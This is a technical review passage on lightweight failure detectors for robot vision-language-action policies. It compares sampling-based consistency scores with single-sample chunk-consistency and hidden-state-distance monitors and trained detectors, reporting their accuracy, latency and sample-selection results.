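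Sharing the encoding also saves less time when encoding is only a small part of the work. X-VLA takes 136 ms per decision on an RTX 5090, and its vision-language part takes only 17 ms of that. Seligmann and colleagues found that none of the 32-sample scores they tested could run on X-VLA in real time, so they recorded the robots' observations and computed these scores afterwards.

Tests on large policies have mostly used 10 or 32 samples per decision. The 256 samples in some STAC experiments came from small diffusion policies, which handle large batches more easily. Little evidence shows how much the extra samples improve accuracy, and nobody seems to have compared 10, 32 and 256 samples on the same large policy. In Lee and Har's tests of π0.5, going from two ordinary samples to five raised the ROC-AUC of the samples' variance by less than one percentage point. STAC may benefit more, since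 small sets of samples differ more by chance.

### How a delay can harm control

While the policy is computing, the robot either waits or carries on with its old chunk. If it carries on, the new chunk is based on an outdated image. A hand moving at 20 cm per second travels 2.2 cm in the extra 110 ms that ten samples take on the A40, which is enough to miss the handle of a mug. If the robot waits, it moves in short bursts, unlike the smooth movements in the demonstrations. Seligmann and colleagues point out that added delay can push a robot into out-of-distribution situations, so a slow monitor could cause some failures.

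How much a delay matters depends on how often the robot needs a new chunk. If it executes ten actions per chunk at 20 actions per second, the policy has 500 ms to compute the next chunk, which is enough for ten samples on the A40. If it executes one action per chunk at the same rate, the policy has 50 ms, which is too short for even one sample.

The robot could also act on the first sample immediately while a second GPU draws the others for the monitor. This would delay only the alarm but require another GPU.

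### Comparing one chunk with the next

A monitor can avoid the extra samples by using only the chunks that the robot was going to execute anyway. Seligmann and colleagues combine two scores of this kind in a detector called VLA-FAIL. One of them, action chunk consistency (ACC), is a relative of STAC that compares single chunks instead of whole sets:

1. The program takes the timesteps that the previous chunk and the new chunk both cover.
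2. For each of the hand's three position coordinates, it averages the absolute difference between the old and the new prediction.
3. It divides this average by the distance v between the largest and smallest new position in that coordinate. If the robot hardly moves, it uses a fixed minimum for v instead.
4. It averages the three results.
5. It smooths the score over time.

As formulas,

raw score = mean over coordinates of (mean |old − new| / v)

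smoothed score = 0.9 · previous smoothed score + 0.1 · raw score

Suppose the new plan lies 2 cm to the side of the old one, measured along one coordinate. If the hand covers 20 cm during the shared timesteps, while passing the milk carton, the raw score is 0.1. If it covers only 2 cm, while lowering the mug into the sink, the raw score is 1. Dividing by v therefore gives the same gap a higher score during slow, precise movements.

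The smoothing reduces the effect of an occasional change of plan on the score. A single raw score of 1 raises the smoothed score by only 0.1, and the effect then fades. But smoothing also delays alarms. If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score takes seven decisions to pass 0.5. On most of the physical tasks in this study, the robots executed ten actions per decision, so seven decisions would take 70 timesteps.

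ACC should also rise less than STAC when a policy settles on one of several good routes. If the robot starts to execute a chunk that passes the carton on the left and the next chunk also goes left, ACC stays at zero because it doesn't use the earlier samples that would have passed it on the right.

*SAFE* had already compared the original STAC, run with ten samples, with a one-sample version. On unseen tasks, the one-sample version did much better for π0 (a ROC-AUC of 69.4% against 47.9%) and slightly worse for π0-FAST (81.2% against 85.3%).

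### Distance from familiar hidden states

VLA-FAIL's other score checks whether the policy's hidden states look unfamiliar. It uses the features just before the network's last layer, where there is one list of numbers for each future timestep in the chunk. Before the robot starts work, the program runs the policy over its training data and records the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these features, separately for each position in the chunk. During a rollout, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance for each position:

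distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The failure score is the largest of these values. The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. A feature that usually varies by 2 and is off by 6 contributes 9 to the squared distance, while an independent feature that usually varies by 0.5 and is off by 3 contributes 36.

The program always uses the same starting noise for this calculation because varying the noise can make detection less accurate. When Seligmann and colleagues tested another detector of unfamiliar states, random network distillation, on features computed with changing noise, its average area under the precision-recall curve on π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49.

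VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. On the RTX 5090, it increased decision time from 136 to 139 ms for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 ms for π0.5. It needs no failed rollouts, but the hidden-state score requires the policy's fine-tuning data and a little over an hour of preparation.

### How the researchers measured accuracy and delay

Precision is the share of a monitor's alarms that are correct, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. This area is 1 for a perfect score and about equal to the failure rate for a random one.

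Results for different policies are hard to compare because the share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the policy fails. On LIBERO-Plus, X-VLA failed in about 36% of its rollouts and π0.5 in about 16.5%. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the failures of either policy and flags 10% of the successes. Then 82% of its alarms would be correct for X-VLA but only 61% for π0.5, because π0.5 has more successes that the monitor can wrongly flag.

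Seligmann and colleagues introduce the penalized detection time to account for when alarms occur. At a given threshold, it is the average time of the first alarm in failed rollouts, as a fraction of the rollout, with a missed failure counted as 1. They plot it against precision for all useful thresholds and compute the area under the curve from a precision equal to the failure rate to a precision of 1, where a smaller area is better. Since the detection time never exceeds 1, the worst possible area is 1 minus the failure rate, so this measure also depends on the policy.

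The measure doesn't require anyone to mark when each failure happened, so it can't tell whether an alarm came before the failure.

### Thirty-two samples against one

In the six physical tasks, the robot stacked small blocks, put red cubes in a drawer, stacked cups, moved a toy carrot from a pan to a pot, stood one T-shaped object on another, and put a cup of the requested color into a toy mixer. Many rollouts had changed positions or unfamiliar objects. Every physical rollout ran to the time limit, even after a success, so its length couldn't indicate the outcome. The simulated tests used about 2,400 rollouts per policy in each of four groups of LIBERO-Plus tasks.

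The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve. The flow-matching loss measures how well the policy can remove noise added to its own chunk.

| Score | Samples | X-VLA, physical | π0.5, physical | X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus | π0.5, LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-chunk entropy (ACE) | 32 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| STAC | 32 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Flow-matching loss | 32 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
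| ACC | 1 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Hidden-state distance | 1 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| ACC and hidden-state distance combined | 1 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Random score | – | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

ACC has the highest average in three of the four columns and is second to STAC in the other. This is strong evidence that a monitor doesn't need 32 samples, especially since the test favored the sampling scores. The researchers computed those scores from recordings, so the long computing times couldn't disturb the robot as they could during live operation.

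ACC also had a small advantage, because the researchers chose its smoothing and its minimum for v using the cups task and one group of LIBERO-Plus tasks, both of which count in the results. However, they also tuned ACE's bin width for each policy. Dividing by v was important in simulation, where it raised ACC's area from 0.75 to 0.96 on the long LIBERO-Plus tasks with X-VLA.

Sampling still did better in some cases. On the mixer task with π0.5, ACE had an area of 0.93 and ACC had 0.85. On LIBERO-Plus with π0.5, ACE was nearly level with ACC in precision and recall. It also had the best detection-time area of all the scores (lower is better), at 0.43 compared with 0.46 for ACC and 0.47 for the combined detector.

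Seligmann and colleagues recommend the combined detector because it did well on nearly every task, but its average precision-recall area is slightly lower than ACC's in every column. Either score can trigger an alarm, so the combination also has the false alarms of both. With π0.5 on the kitchen task, for example, the precision-recall area was 0.99 for ACC alone, 0.62 for the hidden-state distance and 0.74 for the combination. The combination does detect failures sooner, at least with X-VLA, where its detection-time area on LIBERO-Plus was 0.18, compared with 0.27 for ACC.

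The combination looks better at the thresholds an engineer would actually set. For the physical tasks, the researchers calibrated each threshold on 20 successful rollouts with a false-alarm target of 5%. With so few rollouts, the conformal threshold is the largest of the 20 maxima, so one unusual success can make a monitor miss many failures. Averaged over five tasks with π0.5 (without the cups, for which the printed figures repeat those for X-VLA), the results were:

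| Score | Failures caught | Successes left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 46% | 92% |
| STAC | 45% | 93% |
| ACC | 55% | 91% |
| ACC and hidden-state distance combined | 68% | 88% |

Even the combined detector missed about a third of the failures. On the mixer task, it caught 33% of failures and ACC caught 17%, while ACE caught 77% with almost no false alarms.

### Why STAC's results reverse

On LIBERO-Plus, STAC detects failures almost perfectly with X-VLA (an area under the curve of 1.00) and poorly with π0.5 (0.45). The lower failure rate of π0.5 can't explain the drop, because the area is 1 at any failure rate if every failed rollout scores higher than every successful one. On the physical tasks the order reverses, with 0.48 for X-VLA and 0.78 for π0.5, so STAC doesn't simply suit X-VLA better.

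For π0.5, short chunks may be responsible. In simulation, its chunks had only five timesteps, compared with 20 for X-VLA, so two successive chunks could share at most four. Agia and colleagues had found that STAC catches fewer failures when decisions are close together. Short overlaps also hurt ACC, but it still had some ability to detect failures with a single shared timestep.

The physical results for X-VLA need another explanation. On five of the six tasks, STAC's area was below the failure rate, which means that failed rollouts tended to have lower scores than successful ones. Its detection-time area on these tasks was the worst possible.

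One possible cause is the idle time after a success. The policies had learned to return the arm to its starting position and hold it still until the time limit. STAC's constant β determines how far apart two chunks must be to count as different, and the researchers set it from the median distance between samples. If the program recalculates β at every decision, shrinking all distances by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. The tiny jitter of an idle arm could then score as high as a real change of plan, and successful rollouts would look inconsistent. X-VLA's samples seem to lie very close together, since ACE needed bins 50 times narrower for X-VLA than for π0.5. ACC avoids the same problem by setting a minimum for v.

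This explanation would also fit STAC's near-perfect result in simulation, where LIBERO normally ends a rollout at success and leaves no idle time. It doesn't fit the cups task, where STAC reached 0.98 with X-VLA despite the idle time. Recomputing STAC from the same recordings with a fixed β would test it.

Seligmann and colleagues suggest instead that ACC does better on the physical tasks because it ignores routes the robot never took. If so, its lead should be largest on the cups task, where the demonstrations contain every way of stacking the cups. But ACC and STAC were practically equal there, at 0.97 and 0.98 with X-VLA and 0.60 and 0.61 with π0.5.

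### Detectors trained on failures

Other detectors that need little computation learn from rollouts labelled as successes or failures. One of the two detectors in *SAFE* is a small network that reads the policy's hidden state at each decision and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The failure score is the sum of these numbers so far, and training raises it in failed rollouts and lowers it in successful ones. The calculation takes less than 1 ms, under 1% of the time π0 or π0-FAST takes to make a decision. Park and colleagues' trained detector also needs only one label per rollout. It learns which actions indicate failure by comparing rollouts with one another and comparing moments within a rollout.

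ActProbe, Huang and colleagues' detector, doesn't need a policy's hidden states, so it works even when the policy's owner doesn't reveal them. It uses two numbers from each decision. The first is the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of successive chunks, or between successive actions for OpenVLA, whose chunks don't overlap. The second is the size of the chunk (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), because unusually large corrections often precede a failure. A small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier decisions, combines these numbers with the elapsed time and the task's instruction. The whole calculation takes about 3 ms.

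Huang and colleagues trained all detectors on the same 50 rollouts per task and measured how well they separated failures from successes using only the first quarter of each rollout. The table gives the ROC-AUC on unseen tasks, where RoboCasa is a simulator of household tasks and GR00T another VLA:

| Detector | π0, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, RoboCasa | π0.5, RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
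| ActProbe | 71.4% | 73.8% | 76.3% | 73.8% |
| *SAFE*'s trained network | 58.9% | 67.9% | 61.5% | 71.0% |
| One-sample STAC | 65.2% | – | 73.8% | 66.0% |

One-sample STAC averages 68.3% on the three settings where it applies, compared with 63.8% for the trained network from *SAFE* and 73.8% for ActProbe. Much of ActProbe's advantage on unseen tasks therefore seems to come from measuring consistency, which needs no labelled failures. Learning from failures adds about 5 points.

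Rollout length may have affected these figures, since a quarter of a long rollout contains more decisions than a quarter of a short one.

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) combines actions with hidden states. It first checks whether the initial image and instruction look unfamiliar and, if so, assigns them to one of seven kinds of change, such as a moved camera or different lighting. It then predicts failure with a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The inputs are the kind of change, 14 statistics of the actions so far (such as their average size and how often the gripper command switched) and a compressed average of the hidden states.

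Zhu and colleagues tested the predictor on 1,400 rollouts of OpenVLA under changed conditions, 649 of them failures, and always left the tested task out of the training data. After 60 of up to 220 actions, its ROC-AUC was 85.0%, or 79.1% without the hidden states. It did better than ActProbe and the trained network from *SAFE*, which they retrained on the same rollouts. Hidden states therefore add useful information to the actions, at least when the changes resemble those in training. A change outside the seven kinds would still be classified as one of them.

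All these detectors need failed rollouts, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect on a physical robot. Sampling scores need them at most for tuning. This is an advantage over trained detectors, but not over ACC or the hidden-state distance, which don't learn from failures either.

### Using the samples to choose an action

A monitor with one sample can only accept or reject the policy's proposal, but with ten samples the robot can also pick the best one. Lyu and colleagues tested this with π0 on LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated tasks with different objects. They ran each method 30 times per task and had the robot execute only the first action of each chunk before the policy generated new chunks.

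| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One sample | 56% |
| Random choice from ten samples | 57% |
| Average of ten samples | 66% |
| Sample with the lowest predicted deviation | 73% |

The gain from 56% to 73% came from a learned ranking. The researchers sampled chunks from the policy for images in the demonstrations and measured each chunk's distance from the person's actions. They then trained a small network to predict a high estimate of this distance, which the true distance should exceed only 10% of the time. During a rollout, the robot executes the sample with the lowest estimate. The method also corrects the estimates with conformal prediction, but this adds the same amount to each one, so it doesn't change which sample is chosen.

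The random choice shows that drawing more samples isn't enough by itself. Averaging, which needs no extra training, accounts for 10 of the 17 points. The learned ranking's remaining lead is slightly less than two standard errors with 300 rollouts per method, so taken alone it could be partly luck. The ranking was also best on a physical arm, where it succeeded in 68% and 67% of rollouts on two tasks, compared with 57% and 55% for averaging and 46% and 43% for a single sample. These figures include any harm from the longer computing time, so the two tasks evidently tolerated the delay. One of them, moving a bottle near a cup, requires no fast reactions.

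Both ways of using the samples work less well when there are several good options. Averaging two good routes past the milk carton sends the robot into it. The learned ranking may reject a good route because the person in the demonstration took the other one. Distance from a single demonstration is a rough measure of quality, because in the demonstrations, different people's actions in similar situations were further apart on average (0.272) than the policy's actions were from the person's (0.158).

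If a robot already draws ten samples to choose among them, measuring their disagreement takes almost no extra computation. But when Lyu and colleagues tested a disagreement score on π0, its ROC-AUC was 70% on LIBERO-Object and only 51% to 62% on three other groups of LIBERO tasks. Their own alarms use the Mahalanobis distance between a single hidden state and the hidden states of normal rollouts, which takes 0.3 ms to compute. On the physical arm, this distance reached a ROC-AUC of 91%, compared with 76% for the predicted deviation. It was less reliable on unseen tasks in simulation, with 97% on LIBERO-Object but 58% to 71% on the other three groups.
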